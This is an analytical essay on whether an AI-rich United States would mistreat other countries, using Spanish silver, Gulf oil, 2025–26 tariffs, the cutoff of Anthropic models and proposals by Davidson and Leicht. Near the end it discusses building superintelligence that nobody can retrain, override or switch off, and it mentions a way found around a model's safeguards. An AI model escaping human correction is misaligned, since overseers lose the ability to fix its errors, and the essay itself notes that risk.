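In the 1540s, Spaniards began mining the huge silver deposits at Potosí, in present-day Bolivia. Private owners could run their own mines, and the crown took a fifth of what they produced. *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain* (Drelichman and Voth 2008) estimates that colonial income, nearly all of it silver, made up about 15 percent of crown revenue in the third quarter of the century and 20 to 25 percent later, with a peak of 29 percent in 1587–89.

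Spain was never a rentier state, because taxes always brought in more than silver did. Silver's share of revenue peaked at about 30 percent, close to the share Drago and Laine report for Norway's oil.

Silver gave the crown more freedom than these percentages suggest, because bankers would lend against it. Philip II, who became king in 1556, took short-term loans from Genoese bankers, who expected repayment when the treasure fleets arrived. As security, he gave them bonds that they could sell to wealthy Castilians and that paid interest out of Castile's taxes. He could borrow this way without the approval of the Cortes, the assembly of Castile's main cities, although new taxes required its consent. By 1598 these bonds were worth seven times the crown's annual revenue. Henry VIII of England, who had no silver, never borrowed more than about twice his annual revenue.

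When his debts grew too large, Philip stopped paying them and asked the Cortes for help. After the 1575 default, he wanted to triple the sales tax, and the cities resisted. While they argued, soldiers in the Low Countries who had gone unpaid for more than a year sacked the loyal city of Antwerp, and the revolt against Spanish rule spread. The Cortes then agreed to double the tax, but gained no more control over how the king spent it. Refusing would have put the war at risk, and many of his unpaid creditors were prominent citizens of the same cities.

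After the English defeated his Armada in 1588, Philip needed another new tax. This time the cities attached conditions and set up a commission to enforce them. The commission never stopped the crown from diverting the money, and later kings filled it with their own men. After 1663, the Cortes met only for ceremonies.

Drelichman and Voth argue that without silver, the king would have had to ask the Cortes before going to war. This supports the indirect route, in which income from elsewhere frees leaders from their own citizens. It also suggests that such income can weaken a parliament long before it replaces taxes, as long as lenders trust the income. AI income might do the same for an American president, but the effect could be small because the United States already owes roughly seven times its annual revenue without such income.

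Silver was only one reason the Cortes lost power. Ferdinand and Isabella had already brought the nobles, courts and church under royal control by the early 1500s. Charles V, Philip's father, crushed a revolt by Castile's cities in 1521, more than two decades before mining began at Potosí. Drelichman and Voth themselves say that nobody can work out what would have happened without the silver.

### Did silver make Spain more warlike?

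Spain's American treasure paid for wars. Under Charles V, short-term borrowing rose almost in step with treasure imports. Philip II borrowed heavily to fight the Ottomans and the Dutch, and the Armada alone cost about a year's revenue. Drelichman (2005) argues in *All that glitters* that this credit let Spain's kings pursue a more expansive imperial policy than any other state of the time.

But Charles had been fighting France on and off since 1521, well before the great silver mines were producing, and France fought the same wars without any such mines. Drelichman and Voth don't compare how often Spain went to war with and without silver. Their evidence better supports the claim that silver let Spain fight longer and more expensive wars than the claim that it made Spain's kings want to fight. Spain recognized Dutch independence in 1648, a year after the crown's sixth bankruptcy, which fits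 the idea that money had been keeping the war going.

Spain is weaker evidence about the direct route, because it still needed foreigners. Its soldiers' pay depended on German and Genoese bankers, who sometimes charged well over 20 percent interest. Philip defaulted on them several times, but he also settled with them because he wanted to borrow again. After the default of 1575, he reached a settlement in 1577, and lending resumed the following year. Some contracts reduced his payments in bad times, according to *Mauricio Drelichman*, a University of British Columbia page about Drelichman's research.

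The Dutch were in a different position. Before the silver boom, Castile's most important export was fine wool, much of it sold to cloth makers in the Low Countries. Silver drew workers and capital away from wool, so Castile came to need these customers less, and the crown then spent most of eighty years at war with the Dutch. Religion and Philip's claim to rule the Dutch explain the war better than this reduced need does. Philip was trying to keep a rich territory, so he still had a use for its people.

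Spain gave its worst treatment to the miners, the people it most needed. From the 1570s, Spanish officials forced roughly 13,000 Andean men a year to work at Potosí. This is consistent with the direct route, since few miners could safely refuse to work, which left them little leverage.

### Beckley's rogue superpower

Few scholars have applied the idea of declining need to the modern United States. The political scientist Michael Beckley did so in *Rogue Superpower* (2020), without assuming anything like AGI. He argued that most other large economies are aging faster than the United States, so they will have fewer workers and soldiers and less to offer as partners. He also argued that automation will let American companies make at home what they used to buy from countries with cheap labor. Beckley expected Americans to feel less dependent on foreign partners than they had in generations,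 and he thought the United States might become a "rogue superpower" as a result.

Beckley also saw America's liberal leadership as a product of the Cold War. His later Stimson Center essay, *A Free World That Works*, argues that the United States built its system of alliances and open trade to rebuild ruined allies and defeat threats that have since disappeared. This part of his argument concerns fear of a rival more than economic need. In the model of a hegemon's effort, automation reduces *s*, the hegemon's share of its partners' output, while the end of the Cold War reduced *h*, the harm it could avert by treating them well.

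By April 2025, Beckley thought events had proved him right. In *The Age of American Unilateralism* (2025, also published in *Foreign Affairs*), he described the United States as "aggressive, powerful, and increasingly out for itself," with tariffs approaching those of the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930. The United States did raise tariffs, but it may have done so for reasons other than the ones he gave.

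### Trade and rivals since 1930

A simple measure of a country's economic need for others is how much it trades. American exports and imports together were about 9 percent of GDP in 1960, peaked at about 31 percent in 2011 and have since fallen to about 25 percent. So the United States has become somewhat less dependent on trade since 2011, as Beckley's argument requires, but it remains far more dependent than when it built its alliances.

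The table compares four years in which the United States made important choices about how to treat other countries.

| Year | Trade as a share of GDP | Main rival | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | About 10% | None as threatening as the later Soviet Union | Raised tariffs sharply and had no permanent alliances |
| 1949 | About 9% | Soviet Union | Was paying for Europe's recovery and helped found NATO |
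| 1995 | About 22% | None | Joined the new WTO and prepared to expand NATO |
| 2025 | About 25% | China | Raised tariffs on allies and cut aid by more than half |

The strongest counterexample to the direct route is 1949. The United States needed foreign trade no more than in 1930, but it was giving western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan and promised to help defend it. The most obvious difference is that the United States now feared the Soviet Union would dominate a poor and divided Europe. Americans had also seen the results of the tariffs and isolation of the 1930s.

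The United States treated some countries badly even while it feared the Soviet Union. It helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, partly because it feared communist influence there.

Much higher trade might explain how the United States treated its partners in 1995, but rivalry can't, because the Soviet Union no longer existed. Together, trade and rivalry account for the first three of the four years fairly well. But in 2025 the United States had a lot of trade and a powerful rival, so both explanations predict that it would have treated its partners unusually well. Four years from one country's history are limited evidence, but they suggest that another factor influenced its behavior in 2025.

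Trade's share of GDP can also be misleading, because a country may spend little on the imports it would find hardest to replace. A better test would follow a single product that the United States once needed badly and then learned to produce for itself.

### The Gulf after the shale boom

The best candidate is the decline in American dependence on foreign oil. In 2005, net imports supplied about 60 percent of the petroleum Americans used. Companies then learned to extract oil from shale rock, and by 2020 the United States was exporting more petroleum than it imported. Imports from the Persian Gulf fell from nearly 2.8 million barrels a day in 2001 to roughly half a million in 2024.

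If dominant states treat others worse when they need them less, the Gulf states should have lost American protection as the United States came to rely less on imported oil. One episode seems to fit this prediction. In September 2019, drones and missiles knocked out about half of Saudi Arabia's oil production. The United States blamed Iran, and Donald Trump wrote that America no longer needed Middle Eastern oil but would help its allies. He imposed more sanctions and sent troops and air defenses, but did not strike Iran. In 1991, when it relied much more on imported oil, the United States had gone to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. But the two attacks are hard to compare, because Iraq had conquered a whole country.

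Since then, the relationship has grown closer. In October 2025, weeks after Israel bombed a building in Qatar's capital, Trump signed an order saying the United States would treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to American security. The following month, he signed a defense agreement with Saudi Arabia, and his government approved sales of advanced AI chips to Saudi and Emirati companies.

This counts against a simple version of the direct route, though the United States still needed the Gulf. Oil has a world price, so a war there can make gasoline more expensive in Texas even if it is made from American oil. The Gulf states also found other ways to be useful when the United States needed less of their oil. They buy American weapons, invest in American companies and have cheap energy for data centers.

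The promise to Qatar was also easy to make because any later president can cancel it. It was an executive order, whereas a defense treaty would have needed the Senate's approval.

### What suppliers of AI inputs received

If the United States treats countries well because it needs them, those that supply its AI industry with chips, chipmaking machines and minerals should have received better treatment than others since 2025.

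Tariffs show no such pattern. In April 2025, the Trump administration based each country's new tariff on its trade surplus with the United States. The US trade deficit with Taiwan was about $74 billion, or 64 percent of the roughly $116 billion in goods it imported from Taiwan. The administration halved that percentage and announced a 32 percent tariff. Under this formula, countries tended to face higher tariffs if Americans bought a lot from them, unless they bought a lot of American goods in return.

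By August, the rate was 20 percent for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and 15 percent for Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which supply chipmaking materials, memory chips and chipmaking machines. Kenya supplies almost nothing that AI companies need, yet its rate was 10 percent.

However, the April order exempted chips, energy and many critical minerals, whatever country they came from, and the administration soon exempted smartphones and computers too. The administration took more care to protect the goods it needed than the countries that made them. A Taiwanese chipmaker benefited, but a Taiwanese machine tool maker still had to pay the tariff.

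Taiwan did get better terms in January 2026, when the United States agreed to lower its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent and Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in American chip production and related industries. Taiwan had bargaining power because the United States needed its chips, but it had to help reduce that need. In the earlier model of promises, each new chip factory in Arizona improves the American outside option and makes a later breach more tempting.

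The Supreme Court struck down these tariffs the next month, and the administration turned to other trade laws. The original rates are still evidence of how the administration chose to treat each country.

That January, Trump also threatened the Netherlands and seven other European countries with tariffs because they opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, even though the United States depends on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. He withdrew the threat within days, after talks with NATO's secretary general, and the tariffs never took effect.

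### Pax Silica

The clearest benefit the United States has offered to countries in the AI supply chain is membership of Pax Silica, a grouping the State Department started in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs. Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands joined at a summit in June 2026, according to IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The United States offered $50 million in assistance, a training program with Stanford University, and a platform, Pax Pass, to help move valuable AI goods between members.

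In November, the United States and nine partners signed another declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes plans for a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to check cargo in Panama, but it is unclear how the government will finance them.

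These sums are small. The $50 million announced in June would replace less than 0.2 percent of the more than $30 billion that the United States cut from foreign aid in 2025. Still, the pattern fits the direct route, because much of the lost aid had gone to poor countries that supply little for AI, while the new money is for countries in the AI supply chain. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which has much of the world's cobalt, lost aid along with its neighbors, but in December 2025 it also signed a minerals partnership with the United States, which was trying to end the war in eastern Congo.

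Membership in Pax Silica has not shielded countries from the effects of American withdrawals from international agreements and organizations. The United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, and that month Trump ordered withdrawals from 66 other international organizations. When the United States leaves an organization, Japan, a Pax Silica member, loses an American partner there just as Kenya, a nonmember, does. A government that wants to reward only the countries it needs will therefore prefer a group whose members it can choose.

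The United States withdrew from far more organizations than one would expect from Ross and Voeten's estimates for oil, though membership in many of the 66 involves few obligations. AI supplied only a tiny part of federal revenue at the time, so income from AI can't have caused the withdrawals.

### Who may use the best AI

Access to frontier AI may be worth more to American allies than any aid program. The Biden administration's rule on exports of advanced chips and AI models placed almost no restrictions on a small group of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Poland and several other NATO members were outside that group and would have faced limits. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

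In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Mythos and Fable, with no exception for allies. The order applied to every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Sorting users by nationality was impractical, so the company switched off both models for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reports that by several accounts this was the first American export control aimed at particular AI models.

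The Netherlands joined Pax Silica 13 days into the cutoff, while the order still barred Dutch users from both models. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30.

The administration may have been worried about security. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, though the company thought the flaw was minor. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that the government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, which fits this explanation. The Pentagon was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026), but that can't explain everything, because OpenAI also agreed to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a handful of American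 companies and organizations that the White House had approved.

The government then took a larger role in deciding who gets new models. An executive order in early June asked companies to let the government preview their most advanced models before any other trusted partner, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI companies would need approval for their lists of partners, though the White House called participation voluntary.

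Britain is a useful test because it provides something the United States could use. Its AI Security Institute tests new models for dangerous abilities, and former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage says it has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Anthropic nevertheless released Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving the model to the institute, though comparable American organizations did receive it. This was the first time a major model had been kept from the British before release, according to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cybersecurity agency received only the older Mythos 5, after months of talks.

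Anthropic did not explain its decision, and the British institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But later that month, the White House said it wanted American officials to review new models before British testers saw them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House had reversed this policy by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

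Two days later, it was still unclear whether the government's new framework allowed companies to share models with foreign governments, because the administration had not published the framework (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). Allies have therefore regained some access but have no firm right to keep it. Britain's expertise may have helped reverse the policy, but nobody has shown that it did.

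Losing customers has changed American policy before. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, recalls what happened after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how the United States spied on foreigners' communications. Kerry was acting commerce secretary and expected a disaster for American technology companies abroad. Barack Obama at first reassured Americans that one program did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. As the commercial damage became clear, his administration disclosed more about its surveillance, and in 2014 it gave foreigners additional safeguards.

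Kerry thinks the 2026 cutoff "brands allies as adversaries" in the same way. Some 46 countries were already paying for about 135 projects to develop AI under their own control, and the cutoff gave them another reason to. If American AI companies lose enough foreign business, they may press their government to make access more reliable. That pressure would fade if the companies no longer needed foreign customers, as the direct route predicts.

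### Party politics and China

Changes of government explain much of the variation in how dominant states treat others that economic need does not. Trump took the United States out of the Paris agreement in 2020, Biden brought it back in 2021, and Trump left again after returning to office. American dependence on trade changed little over those years.

Personal politics also mattered in 2025. Trump put a 50 percent tariff on many Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of his ally Jair Bolsonaro, although the United States sold more to Brazil than it bought. In October, his Treasury gave Argentina, whose president he admired, a $20 billion currency swap to support the peso. Argentina has lithium, but Brazil has large deposits of rare earths, so American need for minerals can't easily explain why Trump treated the two countries so differently.

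In *Has the United States Gone Rogue?*, a Foreign Affairs interview, Beckley says the change has causes beyond one president. He has a point about trade, since Biden kept most of Trump's earlier tariffs on China and angered allies with the way he subsidized American chip factories and electric cars. But Biden also rejoined international organizations and worked closely with NATO, so presidents still have a lot of choice, whatever the long-term trend.

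Another possible cause is rivalry with China. In *Reading Schmitt in Beijing*, Steil argues that China's rise provoked America's illiberal turn. If so, China has had nearly the opposite effect from the one the Soviet Union had in 1949. This may be because the Soviet Union traded little with the West, while China sells to almost everyone and can learn from technology that reaches it through other countries. American officials may therefore see an ally with access to frontier AI as a possible leak as well as a partner. This could explain why they want allies in a chip supply group but hesitate to share the best models with them, though it doesn't explain tariffs on Japanese cars.

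The administration's AI strategy aims to spread American AI throughout the world, and the administration created a program to promote those exports. This suggests that an expectation that AI would make partners unnecessary doesn't explain why it treated them badly before AI income had replaced anything. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the June cutoff showed that the strategy no longer guided decisions in Washington. The quick reversals that followed fit his complaint about inconsistency better than a settled plan to do without foreigners.

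## What besides economic need could make such a state treat others well?

Since 2025, elections and rivalry with China have explained American foreign policy better than economic need has. A hegemon that needed nothing from other nations might therefore have other reasons to restrain itself. It might fear what they could do to it, or want to keep them from siding with a rival. Its voters might object to cruelty, and its courts might forbid it. AI could weaken these reasons as well as the economic one.

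### Nuclear weapons

In the earlier model of a hegemon's effort, fear of harm (*h*) can replace a share in its partners' output as a motive. Nuclear weapons are the most obvious thing to fear. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that even a country far ahead in AI could not fully dominate a rival that could survive a nuclear attack and strike back. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the United States has only a limited ability to coerce Russia on matters that Russian leaders consider vital.

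AI might remove that protection by finding all of a rival's weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or shooting down the missiles that survived. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that it will. Submarines are hard to find in noisy oceans, and each can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous. The attacker also couldn't test its plan in advance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them.

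Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford large fleets of satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. In his example, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so adding missiles is cheaper than stopping them. Stopping them would become cheaper if AI lowered the price of an interceptor to $100,000, but that is a hundredfold cut. The tenfold cut he forecasts would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile, so the hegemon would have to outspend its opponent, which a very rich one could do.

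Most middle powers have no nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan rely on an American promise to defend them, which would not protect them from the United States. Britain normally keeps one armed submarine on patrol, and its missiles come from a stock that it shares with the US Navy. A hegemon trying to disarm Britain would have far fewer weapons to find than one trying to disarm Russia.

Nuclear threats are believable only when a country's survival or territory is at stake. Britain could not plausibly threaten nuclear war over a tariff or losing access to an AI model. So nuclear weapons may deter an AI-rich state from conquering a few countries, but hardly any country could use them to keep such a state from neglecting it.

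### Sabotage, disease and territory

Countries without nuclear weapons could still disrupt a hegemon's supply of chips, corrupt the data its AI systems learn from, or attack its data centers. A hegemon that earned most of its income from those data centers would have a lot to lose. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that other nations might steal AI models or launch strikes if they expected one AGI project to end up ruling the world. It gives this as a reason for the project to offer outsiders major benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their independence. But Pimpale thinks such interference works only if it comes early, because a leader with a large enough head start will already have trained the AI it needs.

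A country can also harm others through neglect. If AI makes it easier to design a dangerous virus, a release in a country with weak controls could spread everywhere. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, suggest that leading states could reward countries that follow safety rules with access to AI's benefits. The hegemon might have more reason to cooperate as AI improves, unless it found it easier to protect itself with vaccines and closed borders.

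Some countries have leverage because of where they are. In 1986, France and Spain refused to let American bombers fly over them on the way from Britain to Libya. In 2003, Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The United States had to change its plans, but it bombed Libya and invaded Iraq anyway. Long-range drones would make such refusals matter less. Where a location is hard to replace, as Greenland's may be, the hegemon may want to own it.

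Fear can also make a hegemon treat other countries worse. The United States invaded Iraq partly because its leaders said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Eibl and Hertog found that oil-rich rulers answered threats of revolt with repression as well as welfare. Under the model's assumptions, a hegemon averts harm by treating others well, but one with much better weapons might find it easier to disarm the countries it feared.

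### Competition for partners

In 1956, the United States withdrew an offer to help Egypt build the Aswan High Dam. The Soviet Union later helped pay for the dam, and the United States went on to sell Egypt cheap wheat. Egypt had little that either superpower needed economically, but neither wanted to lose it to the other.

If two countries had great AI wealth, they would still compete in this way. Each could afford to offer more, and each would still want military bases, votes at the UN and customers for its AI. But a superpower has less reason to bid for partners if they can't affect who wins. Partners matter now partly because American AI depends on their chips and chipmaking machines. Leicht (2025) warns in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* that once the United States and China settle on their AI strategies, they may leave other countries little room to choose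 their own.

The competition would also end if one side won it. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace a world of independent states with a hierarchy. They don't recommend a close race to prevent this, because racing could start a war or cause people to lose control of AI. An essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) warns that a state might strike first if it thought a rival's AI was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. Smaller countries benefit when superpowers compete for their friendship, but they could easily be among the victims if the competition turned violent.

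### Hume's powerless creatures

A hegemon with no rival and nothing to fear would be in a position David Hume described in 1751. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to make us feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that justice would place no limits on us. They would have no rights, and Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, quotes Hume on their property: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

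Hume thought people need rules of justice about property to live together, because their goods and generosity are limited. These rules are useful to everyone when people are roughly equal in power, because anyone might otherwise lose what they have. On this view, the strong gain nothing by following them when dealing with someone who can't fight back.

Hume also thought that extreme abundance would make justice unnecessary. A world with AGI would still have scarce land and political control, so it would not meet Hume's condition.

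In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, he similarly argued that rulers have a weaker duty than individuals to keep their promises to one another, because nations can do without each other more easily than individuals can. In the *Enquiry*, he added that Europeans' superior power had tempted them to abandon both justice and humanity in their treatment of Native Americans. His account therefore implies that humanity could fail when the weak had no other protection.

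Many philosophers object that Hume's account of justice excludes the people who most need it. Martha Nussbaum, for example, argues that we owe people justice because of their dignity, whether or not they can help or harm us. Hume's defenders usually reply that he excluded the powerless from justice but not from morality, since the laws of humanity still forbid us to abuse them.

Zagorac considers that protection too weak. In Hume's account, we can feel compassion for anyone, but we mostly act on it for people close to us. Hume considers some kindness a duty, such as parents' care for their children, but much of it only admirable. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that the creatures can obey, give up their possessions and resent their low status. They still have no part in making the rules of justice and don't benefit from them. A small country in this position could protest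 at the UN, but it could not count on any rule to protect it.

These critics may be right that the strong have obligations to the weak, and Hume may also be right that self-interest gives the strong no reason to meet them. If so, a hegemon that no longer needed or feared anyone would still have obligations, but would meet them only if its leaders or voters cared enough.

### Would voters care?

Only the United States had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, but it did not use them to dominate the Soviet Union. In Rodriguez's interview, Winter-Levy gives public opinion as one reason. American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they didn't want the world to see them as aggressors. Fear probably mattered too, because the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe.

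In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology such as AI. Their examples include the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented forceps for difficult births in the early 1600s and kept the design secret for more than three generations. Many mothers and babies died who might have lived. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its 1959 design for the three-point seat belt for free.

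None of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments depends on whether foreigners have any power. One is that inventors build on knowledge that people all over the world have created, and another is that nobody chooses where to be born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that their argument from human rights loses force once people's basic needs are met, so a hegemon could satisfy that argument by providing food and medicine.

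Voters may agree with such arguments and still keep the money in their own country. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the US government a 50 percent stake in the leading AI companies and pay citizens a 5 percent annual dividend. Sanders argues that everyone should share the gains because AI draws on collective human intelligence. By that reasoning, a Kenyan has as good a claim to the dividend as an American, but the bill would pay it only to Americans.

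Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth about $7.7 trillion, so a yearly payout of 5 percent on a half share would be about $190 billion. That is roughly $560 per person if shared only among Americans, or $23 if shared with everyone in the world. Alaska already shares its oil money only with its residents, and Fortune (2026) reports that its fund will pay each of them $1,200 this year.

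If the government also stopped needing its citizens' work, taxes and military service, their sympathy for foreigners would matter only through their votes. Votes alone can influence a government. Retired Americans do little paid work and no fighting, but politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. But if elections stopped deciding who governed, foreigners would have to rely on the consciences of whoever controlled the AI.

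### Institutions built before the windfall

Norway's courts, parties and civil service were older than its oil industry, and they kept its politicians from taking the oil money. The United States also has institutions much older than its AI industry, and some of them protect foreigners. In 2023, Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds Senate vote or an act of Congress. When the Supreme Court struck down Trump's tariffs in February 2026, foreign exporters benefited even though they have no vote in American elections.

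However, American importers brought that case, because the tariffs were costing them money. If Americans stopped buying much from abroad, fewer of them would have a reason to go to court over the treatment of foreigners. Courts can also enforce only what the law says, and the law gives a president wide powers to restrict exports. Congress can vote to treat other countries badly, too.

If AI replaced citizens as well as foreign suppliers, these institutions would be in more serious trouble. Courts have no army, so they depend on officials and soldiers to carry out their rulings and refuse illegal orders. If a president ordered a human army to seize Greenland, thousands of people might refuse, but a robot army might obey anyone with access to its controls. Castile's assembly continued to exist long after its kings had found ways around it, and Congress could also survive while presidents bypassed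 it.

So American institutions could probably restrain a government that no longer needed foreigners, at least for a while, but they would be much less reliable if it no longer needed Americans either.

### Davidson's two stages

Several writers have proposed ways to keep restraint in the leading state's interest. These measures would make the state need other countries, make mistreating them more harmful to itself, or bind it in advance so that it can't mistreat them later.

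Davidson's plan in Forethought has two stages. In the first, middle powers take advantage of the fact that the United States needs their help to compete with China. He suggests that they host American data centers, threaten to sell chips to China, and adopt American AI widely so that AI companies would lose more by cutting them off. They could also build factories, robots and batteries that AI will need, and those with nuclear weapons could make sure the weapons would survive an attack.

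The United States would again need countries with factories and batteries, but only until it can make its own. Most of the other measures would make mistreating other countries more harmful to the United States. Adopting American AI is the least reliable of these, because a country whose hospitals and banks run on American models may suffer far more from a cutoff than the companies that sell them would.

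Davidson thinks the first stage might be enough, but offers a second in case it isn't. If the United States seemed to be heading for total dominance, middle powers should first ask it to slow down, and also demand that superintelligence be built to refuse to attack other nations or interfere with their independence. The United States could still outgrow everyone else. In return for its giving up conquest, middle powers would cooperate with it economically and promise not to attack its data centers. Davidson also suggests training the AI to guarantee middle powers equal access to frontier models, which would protect them from neglect as well as conquest.

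This would bind the leader in advance, and Davidson thinks a country that doesn't want to conquer anyone might see that as a small sacrifice. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AGI might let countries bind themselves in ways they can't today.

Davidson himself raises serious objections. The promise would be binding only if the United States had no way to break it, including by retraining the AI, switching it off, replacing it with a stronger one, changing the law, or bombing its data centers. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, which Americans might well consider insane.

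Other countries would also have trouble checking that the promise was binding. Even if inspectors could confirm that one system had learned to refuse an order to attack, they would still need to know whether the government, perhaps with help from other AI systems, could overpower it. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. He expects that, in practice, people would hand over control gradually, with no clear point at which this became irreversible.

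Another difficulty is that nobody could correct an AI that nobody can override. If its designers had made a mistake, the safeguard against American conquest could become the loss of control that Rendall and colleagues fear. A weaker safeguard might be safer. If the United States had to retrain its military AI openly before it could attack an ally, an attack would be harder, though still possible, and the ally would at least get some warning.

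Forethought describes another way to bind the leader, in which a coalition of democracies develops AGI together. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The agreement would expire after some years, because its designers can't know what arrangement will suit a world with AGI. Partners would have a say before the AI was powerful enough for the leader to ignore them. But the country with most of the data centers might still be able to seize them.

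### A $500 billion model

Leicht's preferred strategy is for middle powers to supply what AI developers need and to trade data center sites for access to models. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) also urge them to compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies. That could make these countries richer, but it would not by itself make the United States need them.

If the United States proved too unreliable, they would have to build their own frontier model. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join later. His rough figures break down as follows.

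| Expense | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and data centers to hold them | 275–300 |
| Keeping public support, for example by subsidizing electricity bills | 80 |
| Staff, including researchers from American companies | 65 |
| Rented computing power and existing supercomputers | 25 |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and electricity grids | 13 |
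| Access to foreign AI agents at the start | 3 |

The chips would come from Nvidia, so the US government could block the sale. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield." If the US withheld chips, the coalition would withhold the Dutch machines and other supplies needed to make them. This would hurt Nvidia too, so it would have a reason to lobby for the coalition in Washington. The danger is that the coalition would use its best leverage to protect the project and have little left for anything else.

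Analysts disagree about whether the money would be enough. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized economies could probably pool enough computing power to build frontier models in the next few years, but would need much more investment to keep up. Brookings notes that five American technology companies are expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, which no coalition of middle powers could match. Leicht considers such comparisons misleading because those companies need computing power to serve billions of users, and a new project would not.

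If U.S. allies had their own AI model, the United States would gain less by mistreating them, though the model wouldn't make the United States need them. An ally with its own AI wouldn't have to come back and accept worse terms after the United States broke a promise.

Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen, because finance ministries would have to borrow heavily for a speculative project with no obvious customers. He also rejects the cheaper option of building a model that stays a few months behind the best. If the United States withholds its best models, he argues, a second-best model is little help, and if it doesn't, countries would do better to buy American ones. But the cutoff of June 2026 lasted less than three weeks. If future cutoffs are as short, a slightly worse model could keep hospitals and banks running until access returned.

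### Owning a piece of the winner

Davidson suggests that middle powers could invest billions or even trillions of dollars in AI companies in return for guaranteed access. Foreigners already own some of the industry. SoftBank, for example, has a stake in OpenAI. If Leicht's coalition spent its $500 billion on shares instead, it could buy about 6.5 percent of Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Foreign shareholders would get a share of the profits but little control, since founders hold most of the votes at several of these companies. The direct route takes away America's stake in other countries' success. American ownership of factories in Europe would do more to restore that stake than foreign ownership of American shares, which gives the foreign owners a stake in American success.

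Foreign shareholders would still discourage mistreatment somewhat. If the US government seized their shares, other investors would be afraid to put money into American companies, which need enormous sums to build data centers. Once the companies could pay for everything out of their own profits, the prospect of losing investors would deter the government much less. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, so a country can't assume that its property abroad will be safe in a crisis.

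### Sharing the benefits

Leading countries could also agree to share what they gain from AI. Dennis and colleagues describe three ways to do this. Other countries could get the computing power and data to develop their own AI, access to finished systems, or some of the money made from AI.

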